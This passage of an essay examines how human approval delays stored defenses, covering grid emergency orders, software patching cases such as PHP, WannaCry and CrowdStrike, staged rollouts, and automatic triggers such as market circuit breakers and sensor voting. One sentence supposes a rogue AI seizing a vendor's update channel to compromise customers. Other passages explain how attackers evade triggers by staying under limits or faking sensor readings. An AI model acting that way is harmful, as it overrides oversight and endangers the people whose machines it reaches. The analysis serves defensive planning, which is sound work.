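The slowest way to disconnect part of a grid is by government order. Since 2015, section 215A of the Federal Power Act has let the US energy secretary order emergency measures during a "grid security emergency," which covers electronic and physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. The president must first identify the emergency in a written directive or determination. The secretary can then order utilities, without notice or a hearing, to do whatever the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and extending it requires another presidential finding.

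The wait for the president's signature is purely oversight latency, because no device or utility has a technical reason to wait for it. No president used the power in its first nine years, so there is no record of how long getting the signature takes. Even a very quick determination would be too slow for a collapse like the one in Spain, and a call to the White House would probably have taken longer than the nine minutes on the Texas timers.

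Utilities don't have to wait for the president to protect their own systems. Under the industry rules that applied in 2003, operators already had both the authority and the duty to shed load in an emergency, and ERCOT relied on its own authority in 2021. A federal order is useful when the government has secret intelligence about an attack that hasn't started, because the law allows an order when the danger is imminent. It is also useful when the government wants a utility to put a military base ahead of its own customers, which the utility would be reluctant to do on its own. The law protects utilities from penalties if obeying an order makes them break other reliability rules.

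A human check seems reasonable for these decisions, because they involve choosing whose power to cut on evidence that the people affected can't see, and a mistaken order could black out a city that nobody was attacking. The delay caused by the check would do less harm if the president's staff and the utilities had agreed beforehand on what kind of intelligence would justify which measures, so that the president could approve an order that was already prepared.

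The energy secretary also has an older emergency power that requires no finding by the president. The day before the Texas grid nearly collapsed, the department used it to let power plants exceed pollution limits. That could help only plants that could run, and many froze the next night.

### Why people do the reconnecting

Some reconnection is automatic. After a lightning strike or a brief contact with a branch, relays often close a line again within seconds, and by then the fault has usually gone. In 2003 automatic reclosing restored power to most of Toledo. But reclosing a line does not correct an imbalance between the two sides. Near Niagara Falls, three lines reconnected Ontario with New York at 16:10:56, when Ontario was severely short of generation, and they disconnected again 14 seconds later.

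After a full blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid in pieces. Most large power plants need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with plants that can start without it, often hydroelectric ones, or with a neighboring grid that is still running. They add customers in small blocks, because a large block could pull down the frequency and cause another collapse. Before they join two restored sections, they have to match their frequency, voltage and phase. Crews also have to confirm that nobody is working on a line before it goes live.

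Hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco helped Spain and Portugal restore power, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the European Union's energy regulators. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, whereas some places waited four days in 2003. Computers can plan much of this work, but someone still has to find out which equipment is damaged, often by visiting it. Ten extra minutes of checking adds little to a 12-hour restoration and could help prevent a second collapse, which could force operators to start again.

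Reconnecting after an attack is harder, because equipment that looks undamaged may still be under an intruder's control. The second Polish investigation took three months, and no country can leave a city without power in winter for that long. Operators will have to reconnect some equipment before they are sure it is clean, with crews on site who can open the breakers by hand.

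## Pushing software patches

Grid operators can open their own breakers, but a hospital can't repair a flaw in software that another company wrote. It has to wait for a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. A finished patch doesn't protect a machine until the machine is running it. Attackers need an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. How much human decisions matter depends on how long each side takes.

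### From a report to a protected machine

| Step | Who does it | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | The software's maintainers | Judging whether it is real and how dangerous it is |
| Write the fix | Maintainers | Choosing a repair that won't break other programs |
| Test it | Maintainers, sometimes large customers | Reading the results, since computers can run most of the tests |
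| Release it | Maintainers | Choosing the date, and whom to tell beforehand |
| Approve it locally | The machine's owner | Permission to change a working system |
| Install it | Update software or the owner's staff | Nothing if updates are automatic, otherwise finding every affected machine |
| Restart | The owner | A moment when the machine can stop |
| Verify | The owner's staff | Checking that the fix is running and that no intruder got in first |

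The early steps can take years. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use, fixed two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, partly prepared data stayed behind, and PHP later treated it as valid.

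*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces the history of that flaw to an outside audit in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. The options risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes in many extensions that other people maintained. Nobody knew how to take over a server with the flaw, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. A rule for breaking deadlocks might have settled which programs to break, a decision that faster programmers wouldn't have resolved.

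In August 2026 researchers showed that the danger was real, and two months of coordinated repair followed. The last days went like this, in Universal Time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Someone tries an exploit on a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers |
| October 20, 15:00 | The flaws' catalog numbers begin to spread on forums |
| 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on October 21 |
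| 20:00 | Calif, the company that reported the flaws, publishes a video of an exploit by mistake |
| October 21, 02:00 | The earliest of several exploits that Amazon found that day appears |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, ships the fix more than six hours early |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Most of these times come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and Amazon's findings come from Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026). The maintainers needed four and a half hours to change the date. They then held a finished fix for most of another day so that distributors could prepare packages for their users. The PHP Foundation criticized Chainguard because attackers could study Chainguard's early copy of the fix while most owners had nothing to install. Waiting for a human decision had a protective purpose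 here, though it protected less once exploits were circulating.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that, after the release, owners spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed. None of these tasks involved approving the patch, so an accurate list of what each machine runs would have saved more time than faster approval.

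Some owners had other protection in the meantime. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on rules against the exploits about nine hours before the public announcement. This one decision covered all of Cloudflare's customers, including those who pay nothing, although such rules stop only the forms of attack that their writers anticipate. Other owners disconnected their services, including the British government, which took 32 offline, mostly as a precaution.

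### Why owners put off the restart

A program that is already running usually keeps its old code in memory, so a patch may not protect it until the program or the whole machine restarts. An office laptop can restart overnight, but restarting a hospital scanner could interrupt a patient's scan or cut off images that its computer sends to the operating rooms. Hospitals also often wait for the device's maker to confirm that a patch doesn't change how the device works, because changing the software themselves could endanger patients and lead the maker to stop supporting the device.

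In a factory, restarting a controller can mean stopping a furnace or a chemical process that takes days to bring back safely. Many plants save patches that require a restart for a planned shutdown, which may come only once or twice a year. Utilities also test patches first, since a patch that leaves control room operators unable to monitor the system can do as much harm as an intruder. North American grid rules have long given utilities 35 days to evaluate a patch, and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk some other way.

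These delays can be sensible. Under the threshold formula for uncertain alarms, the more disruptive an interruption is, the more likely an attack must be to justify it, and attackers never exploit most flaws. Owners can also block the network path to a vulnerable machine while they wait. Some systems can replace code without stopping, and a hospital with two servers can restart one while the other takes over its work, so patching doesn't interrupt patient care.

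### Current exploitation and installation times

Google's threat analysts estimate that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts this average at 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. The sample includes only flaws that someone exploited, and Google sells security services.

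Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* interprets the average as meaning that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists, but the average alone can't establish that. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches are released and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, yet owners who patched within a week would have stopped nine of the ten attacks. Even immediate patching would not have stopped the tenth.

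Rapid7, another security vendor, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Better detection could explain part of the increase.

Owners are much slower to apply patches. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which CyberScoop describes, examines how more than 13,000 organizations patched flaws on a US government list of flaws attackers are known to use. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share of flaws they fully patched fell from 38 to 26 percent. The report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

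The patching records came from Qualys, which sells software for finding unpatched machines, according to a post on its blog, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Qualys's customers at least scan for flaws, so other organizations may well do worse. But "fully" is a demanding standard, because one forgotten server lengthens the recorded patching time even after a thousand others are safe.

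Those 43 days include time spent deciding, testing, waiting for a quiet night and getting around to the work. A heavier workload seems to explain part of the increase. The median organization faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, and Verizon's analysts wrote that there were often too many flaws and too little time.

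In the more recent PHP repair, Censys, a company that scans the internet, had seen about 42.3 million vulnerable PHP services by October 26, of which 9.9 million had moved to a safe version. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that patching peaked at around 4.3 million services a day on October 22 and 23 and fell to 346,000 a day by the 26th. On October 30, nearly 30 million services still reported a vulnerable version.

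Local approval can't explain most of that remainder. About 24 million services ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the project published at most source code that owners had to build into PHP. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* puts the number that could simply install a finished release at 8.8 million, or 27 percent of the 32.4 million still vulnerable. Abolishing local approval would have helped at most those 8.8 million. The counts are too high because some distributors repair old versions without changing the version number that Censys reads. More than half of all PHP services hide their version.

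Owners who patched slowly also fared better than many experts had feared. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of exploit attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and eventually millions. Yet SC World's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread successful exploitation as of October 26. An exploit had to fit each server's configuration. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) later reported that hackers linked to China had taken over 25 servers. For these flaws, the harm window for most owners evidently lasted days, even though an attempt takes only seconds to send.

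### How AI shortens the attackers' side

AI turned the PHP flaw from a minor problem into an urgent one. Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz told WIRED that the flaw had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one." In early August, researchers at Calif built exploits for it using both OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and their own expertise.

OpenAI and Wiz then found the flaws independently, also with AI tools. If three friendly teams found them within about two months, an attacker might have too, so keeping a flaw secret while preparing a careful repair is riskier than it used to be. The attempt on October 17 is consistent with that concern, but Amazon couldn't tell whether the attacker had discovered the flaw or learned of it from a leak.

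AI can also shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program, find what changed, and work backward to the flaw. People did this long before AI, and the Election Assistance Commission's *Windows Critical Update FAQ* (2025) warns election offices about it in connection with an older Windows flaw. Language models can read the changed code much faster, and *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" this time. The PHP case is weak evidence for this effect because, although new exploits appeared within hours of the release, the leaked video and earlier exploits had already given attackers a start.

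AI mainly helps defenders confirm flaws and write and test patches faster. Suppose that maintainers take 60 days to produce a patch and owners take another 43 to install it. If AI cut the first part to six days, the total would fall from 103 days to 49, and installation would account for 88 percent of the total. The faster patch would help greatly against an attacker who had found the flaw independently, but not against one who waits for the patch and studies it.

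Finding flaws faster also means more patches to install. PHP's next security release came less than a month after the emergency patches and fixed 18 cataloged flaws, some as dangerous as the first two, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws across all*. Website owners who had just restarted everything had to do it again. Languages that rule out memory errors would prevent many such flaws, but rewriting the world's websites in them would take far longer than a month.

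### WannaCry and two months of waiting

Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the flaw that the US National Security Agency had developed. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used the exploit to spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and within days it reached some 200,000 machines in about 150 countries.

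The worm disrupted 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals. The National Audit Office found that it had infected 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted mainly because they had links to infected organizations or had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

On March 17 and again on April 28, the health service's technology agency had told hospitals to install the patch. These orders removed the excuse of not knowing, but they didn't ensure that hospitals installed the patch, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

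An organization that patched in 43 days, the current median reported by Verizon, would have finished patching 16 days before the worm arrived, but it would still have been exposed for 12 days after the exploit became public. Hospitals did not have to react at the speed of a worm, because they could have decided to patch weeks earlier. The case counts against the premise that someone has to activate a stored defense during the attack.

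The most effective response on the day of the attack was accidental. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track infections. This stopped the worm, which shut down whenever the address responded. Defenders can't count on attackers leaving such a switch in place.

### CrowdStrike and 78 minutes of haste

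CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a small file for detecting a new attack technique. The file used 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, an average of roughly 109,000 a minute. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines crashed again each time they started, so they couldn't download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Six days later, about 3 percent of the affected software was still offline.

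The company's automated check contained an error and passed the file. Many customers had held back new versions of the software itself to see how others fared, but this didn't help, because the company sent files of this kind to everyone at once to counter new attacks quickly. Yet loading the file on one ordinary Windows machine would very probably have exposed the fault in minutes.

WannaCry infected computers that were still unpatched 59 days after the fix was released, while a ten-minute delay would have been enough to catch the faulty file in CrowdStrike's update. These cases don't show that one speed is right for all updates, but there is a great deal of time for human review between ten minutes and 59 days.

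### Sending an update in stages

Most large software makers now send an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. CrowdStrike adopted this for its detection files after the outage.

Suppose the company had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the machines and waited two hours. It took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, so the fault would have hit about 85,000 machines and spared 8.4 million. A more cautious schedule might then send the update to 10 percent and wait another six hours, to find faults that appear only on unusual machines. The last customers would then get the update eight hours late.

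Whether that is worth it depends on how fast attackers are working. Let q be the probability that an update is faulty, T the hours of delay, and r the share of waiting machines that attackers compromise each hour for lack of the update. If a crashed machine and a compromised one are equally bad, and the first stage reveals every fault, staging is better when

q > r × T

If one update in 1,000 is faulty and each stage lasts two hours, waiting is justified only while r, the share of waiting machines broken into each hour, stays below 0.05 percent. For 8.4 million waiting machines, that is about 4,200 break-ins an hour, far more than most flaws ever cause. If a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, the limit falls to 420 an hour. A vendor can prepare a slow and a fast schedule and decide beforehand the attack rate at which it will switch.

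Staging has another drawback when attackers don't yet know about the flaw. An attacker may own one of the first machines to get the patch, and can then study the patch while everyone else waits for it. PHP's maintainers objected to Chainguard's early release for the same reason. Software makers can reduce the problem by testing the patch on their own machines and those of trusted customers, then keeping the public stages short.

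### Who can order or carry out a fix

In the United States, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch. Its June 2026 directive replaced a rule that gave agencies two weeks for most newly listed flaws. The deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. If all four are true, the agency has three days to patch and must look for signs of an earlier break-in. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains that the search is required because a patch generally doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

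Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says that less dangerous combinations get 14 or 60 days, and the least dangerous flaws can wait for the next system upgrade. At one agency, CISA found that 1 percent of the flaws needed repair within three days and more than 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. Staff can therefore work on the few urgent flaws instead of treating them all as urgent, and they don't have to argue about priorities each time.

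CISA chose a three-day deadline instead of 24 hours because it considered three days fast but achievable, CISA official Chris Butera said in Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet that deadline. Agencies have until about December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. SecurityWeek notes that the earlier directive had no penalty for missing a deadline.

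CISA urged everyone to install the PHP patch the day it was released, but added the flaws to its list only on October 26, after evidence of exploitation. The listing gave agencies until October 29, eight days after the patch came out and 12 days after Amazon recorded the first attempt. Waiting for proof of exploitation can take longer than the time agencies are then given to patch. The new directive partly avoids this delay by allowing a three-day deadline without such proof if attackers can reach a machine, automate the attack and gain total control.

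CISA can move faster with an emergency directive, which it uses for a specific known or suspected threat. In January 2024 it gave agencies 48 hours to disconnect certain Ivanti remote-access products. In September 2025 it gave them until the end of the next day to update Cisco firewalls that intruders were attacking. Neither kind of directive covers national security systems, and CISA can't use either to make a private hospital or factory install anything.

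The FBI has gone further and deleted malware from servers it didn't own. In early 2021, attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Microsoft released patches on March 2, but these didn't remove the shells. On April 9, a federal court in Texas authorized the FBI to enter infected servers in the United States without telling their owners first. Agents entered hundreds of servers through the shells, copied the shells as evidence, and then deleted them.

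The operation began more than five weeks after the patches came out, and by then most owners had cleaned up their own servers. The FBI didn't install the patches or search for other malicious programs, so an owner who did nothing afterwards was still open to attack. These limits made the request easier to justify, since deleting a known file is much less likely to break a stranger's server than changing its software. They also make the case a poor precedent for governments patching private machines quickly. A court could approve a narrow, pre-tested procedure faster, but the government would still have to find the machines.

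### What automatic updates leave to people

Automatic updating installs each patch without local approval, so the owner no longer has to learn of the flaw, find the fix or choose a day to install it. This is clearly an improvement for home computers and most office machines, because few of their owners could judge a patch. It would have stopped WannaCry on supported machines that restarted in the two months between the patch's release and the attack.

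The vendor still decides what to release, when, and to whom first. With automatic updates, that decision affects millions of machines at once, so an hour of checking by the vendor can replace thousands of separate reviews by customers. This reach also makes the vendor a target. In 2020 intruders hid their own code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A rogue AI that controlled a vendor's update channel could compromise customers' machines without finding a flaw in any of them.

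Owners still have to decide on exceptions. A hospital may exempt its scanners, or a factory its controllers, and somebody has to review those exemptions or they become permanent. TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* quotes analyst Theresa Lanowitz, who recommends assigning responsibility for approval and deployment before an emergency. Owners of software too old to receive updates have a harder choice: pay for a replacement, isolate the machine, or accept the risk.

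A machine that still works after a bad update can sometimes reverse it automatically. Some devices keep the previous version of their software and return to it if the new one fails to start. But reversing a security patch reopens the flaw it fixed, and by then attackers may have the patch to study. If a hospital's scanner stops working after a security update, the hospital has to choose between a broken scanner and one with a known flaw. The vendor can't make that choice remotely because it doesn't know whether the hospital has another scanner.

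## Standing protection, automatic triggers and advance authorization

A hospital that has to choose between a broken scanner and a vulnerable one could have made the choice easier a year earlier by buying a second scanner or deciding in writing which risk it would accept. Owners of other stored defenses can similarly build protection that always runs, let a device activate the defense, or tell their staff in advance what they may do without asking.

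### What filters and lamps achieve in real buildings

Buterin guessed that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4. In occupied buildings, researchers have mostly measured much smaller effects. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) tested portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, in a randomized trial of 91 English care homes (*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*). Residents with a filter in their bedroom had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, against 1.04 for residents of homes without filters. After adjustment, the reduction was 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 36 percent reduction to a 33 percent increase. The filters probably didn't halve infections, but they may have prevented a quarter of them or none.

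In one manufacturer's test, a filter removed more than 99 percent of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes. But residents may catch most infections at close range or by touch, which a filter across the room can't prevent. The bedroom filters also ran on their quietest setting, which cleans 60 cubic meters of air an hour. In a bedroom of 38 cubic meters (an assumed size), that is about 1.6 air changes an hour, while CDC recommends at least five. Hay and colleagues doubted that residents would accept the noise and cold drafts of anything stronger.

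Far-ultraviolet lamps are quieter. Their 222-nanometer light inactivates germs but barely penetrates living skin and eyes, so people can stay in the room, according to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared two Danish care homes that had the lamps with ten that didn't. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home that also had them in bedrooms had 31 percent fewer, a difference compatible with no effect.

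Other differences between the homes probably explain part of the result, since it would be odd if adding lamps made them work less well. For example, the more successful home cleaned its common rooms daily, and the other cleaned them weekly. The researchers didn't assign homes at random, and at least one of them is affiliated with the lamps' maker. They call the results preliminary.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomized trial of an older kind of ultraviolet lamp. Infections didn't differ significantly within the trial's separate cycles, but a model of all the cycles together estimated a 12.2 percent reduction. A French trial, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, should give a clearer answer. It uses 848 lamps in 12 nursing homes. Some of the lamps have a hidden filter that blocks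 the ultraviolet light, so nobody can tell from outside which ones work. The trial's second winter was due to end in April 2026.

A 12 percent reduction wouldn't stop a fast epidemic, but it would give officials more time. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and cleaner air cuts this by 12.2 percent everywhere, to about 2.6. The outbreak would then take roughly 13 percent longer to reach any given size, so officials would have 34 days to respond instead of 30. Many of the approvals that people worry about take less than four days. If the reduction were instead Buterin's factor of 4, each person would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out without any order from officials.

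### Who keeps the filters running

Standing protection still needs people to look after it. Rees, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*, interviewed staff, residents and relatives from the English trial. At one home, night cleaners accidentally put the filters into sleep mode when they wiped the touchscreens, so a colleague corrected them each morning. Staff elsewhere asked for a PIN lock because residents changed the settings by touching the screen in passing. In Denmark, Kristensen and colleagues found a few lamps unplugged. They had also arranged for the bedroom lamps to go off at night because the purple glow could disturb sleep.

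A manager can fix these routine problems in an ordinary week. It is harder to decide in advance how high to run the filters. A care home could keep them quiet in a normal winter and turn them up when an outbreak begins. The extra cleaning would then be a stored defense, but a false activation would cause only a few noisy nights, so a manager could turn the filters up on a rumor. Staff should therefore be able to unlock the PIN-protected controls after the manager has gone home.

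An attacker who knows that a building filters its air could choose a germ that spreads through food or touch. The filters would still block airborne spread, but the people in the building would again depend on someone noticing the attack and choosing a response.

### Software without memory errors

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch. By Google's count, memory errors made up 76 percent of the security flaws in Android in 2019 and less than 20 percent in 2025. Google's engineers achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages. They left most of the old code alone, because people had already found many of its flaws and new code tends to contain more.

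Memory safety works without anyone having to approve anything during an attack, but it covers only one class of mistakes. In December 2021, system owners all over the world had to rush to patch Log4j, a widely used piece of software that records events. Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language, but that didn't help because the flaw was in a feature that worked as its programmers had intended. The feature looked up outside information named in the text that Log4j recorded.

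Memory-safe languages let programmers switch off some checks where they need speed or direct access to hardware, and a reviewer has to judge each exception. As memory errors become rarer, attackers can turn to stolen passwords and mistakes in a program's logic. Owners will still need patches for those mistakes, and can install them automatically where a sudden restart does no harm.

### Five seconds in Chicago

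Where protection can't run all the time, a device can switch it on. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event traders call the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official reconstruction. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm's computer program began selling 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

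The exchange in Chicago had a safeguard for this. Many traders leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down enough to trigger the next. When such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the exchange's computer stops all trades in the contract for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been.

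CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. A single recovery can't prove that, but the timing supports it. Slides from the SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, also date the rebound to the pause, and the program was still selling while prices rose. But the market remained fragile. According to *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting*, a report from the futures industry association FIA, far fewer orders were waiting than before, even after the gap between buying and selling prices had returned to normal.

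The pause applied only to the E-mini. Some individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades, but a blackout can't be canceled afterward. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news. People would then need time to read the news and decide what shares were worth.

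### Four trading days in China

China introduced a much blunter trigger on January 1, 2016. A 5 percent move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of more than 7 percent closed the markets for the day. Both limits tripped on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when the markets closed less than half an hour after opening. That evening the regulator suspended the rule. Shares in Shanghai had fallen 12 percent since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

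The exchanges knew the index at every moment, but the rule itself gave investors a reason to sell. Once the market had fallen 5 percent, they knew that a further drop of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. Economists call this the magnet effect and disagree about how strong it was in China. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed price discovery and made trading more volatile.

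In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts call the two limits in China's circuit breaker too low and too close together. The regulator said the rule did more harm than good but denied that it was the main reason for the slump. The United States halts its stock market for 15 minutes after falls of 7 and 13 percent and closes it only after a fall of 20 percent. In March 2020 the market hit the first limit on four days, and each time trading resumed without hitting the second.

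### Fifteen weeks for a pandemic payment

The World Bank's pandemic bonds failed because they paid out too late. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of them to investors, who received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The Bank would then give that money to poor countries. For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. Deaths had to reach a set total, with at least 20 in a second country, and cases had to be growing fast enough in eligible countries.

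WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but the 12 weeks did not end until late March. The firm that checked the conditions confirmed only in mid-April, about 15 weeks after the outbreak's official start, that the outbreak had met them all. This confirmation released about $196 million from the bonds and related insurance contracts.

The growth condition caused part of the delay, and it was a poor measure. Countries with few laboratories confirm few cases, so the places that most needed money for testing could appear to have little disease. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, although it killed more than 2,200 people, because almost all of the deaths were in one country. A separate cash fund that officials could release at their discretion did pay for the Ebola response, so case-by-case decisions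 were faster there than the automatic rule.

Investors had good reason to want strict conditions, because payments were final. Paying a small amount early on weak evidence, and the rest once the evidence was strong, would have reduced the cost of a mistake.

| Trigger | What it measures | What it does | Cost of a false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago pause | Orders and prices at that instant | Stops one contract for five seconds | Almost nothing |
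| Chinese circuit breaker | A share index at that instant | Closes the markets, possibly for the day | Investors can't sell until the next day |
| Pandemic bonds | Deaths and cases that governments report | Pays out money for good | Investors lose their money |

A good trigger uses a fast, reliable measurement to start an action that does tolerable harm if taken by mistake and that people can quickly undo. Automatic load shedding on the power grid responds to frequency, which can be measured quickly and reliably, but shedding load by mistake leaves homes without power. Against a deliberate attacker, the measurement must also be hard to fake.

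### Staying under the limit

An attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it, but the limit still slows the attack. Suppose a company automatically disconnects any computer that sends out more than 10 gigabytes a day. An intruder who controls one computer and wants 1,000 gigabytes would need a little over 100 days to take them without being disconnected. Without the limit, the theft might take an hour, so the limit gives people much longer to notice it. An intruder who controls 50 computers could finish in just over two days, so the company also needs a limit on the total sent by all its computers.

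Triggers and human reviewers are therefore useful against different attacks. A trigger responds to sudden attacks that leave no time for approval, and it forces a careful attacker to work slowly enough for people to investigate.

Attackers can also falsify the measurements that an automatic trigger relies on. Stuxnet was a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. An early version closed valves while playing back recordings of normal sensor readings, so the operators saw nothing wrong. An automatic trigger using those readings would have stayed off.

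### Setting off a trigger on purpose

Attackers can set off an automatic defense on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a user name can lock out its owner. An intruder who did this to all of a company's administrators just before an attack would keep them from logging in to respond. Such lockouts usually expire after some minutes, which limits the damage.

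How easily someone can fake a signal depends on how much money or effort it takes. On the day of the flash crash, a London trader named Navinder Sarao placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. American authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash, though others dispute how much they mattered. Completed trades are harder to fake on a large scale because they cost money, while canceled orders are nearly free. Changing the frequency of a whole power grid is harder still.

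Repeated false activations can also lead owners to switch a trigger off. China's regulator abandoned its stock market circuit breaker after four trading days, even though no attacker had set it off.

Owners can make a trigger harder to manipulate by combining several sensors. In this illustration, each sensor detects 90 percent of attacks, gives a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases, and fails independently of the others:

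| Rule for activation | Attacks detected | False alarms | Sensors to fake to set it off | Sensors to block to keep it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 99% | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 97% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is the only rule here that forces the attacker to compromise two sensors, whether to cause a false trigger or to block a real one. Nuclear plants use this kind of voting for emergency shutdowns.

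These percentages hold only if the sensors really are independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an old result from software engineering to security systems that use AI:

chance that both checks fail = product of their average failure rates + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both checks. Two sensors that each miss 10 percent of attacks would jointly miss 1 percent if they were independent, but 10 percent if they always missed the same ones. Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee independence, because both products may use the same AI model or similar training data. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs brought less than half of the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed. Owners should therefore test their sensors on the same simulated attacks and count how often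 they fail together.

### Permission to act first

A trigger can respond only to what its designers chose to measure. Ghanem's paper, published in July 2026, proposes a more flexible arrangement. An accountable person defines an action envelope, a set of actions that a machine may take immediately, with bounds on each. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first. The actions in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. The machine might slow down a flood of login attempts, for example, or isolate a computer that is sending out stolen data. People can stop the machine at any time, and they review a sample of its actions afterwards.

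Whether an action belongs in the envelope depends on five things:

- how much harm it does if it is wrong
- how quickly people can undo it
- how long a competent reviewer needs, compared with the time available
- whether an independent check can confirm that it was right
- whether an attacker can influence the information behind it

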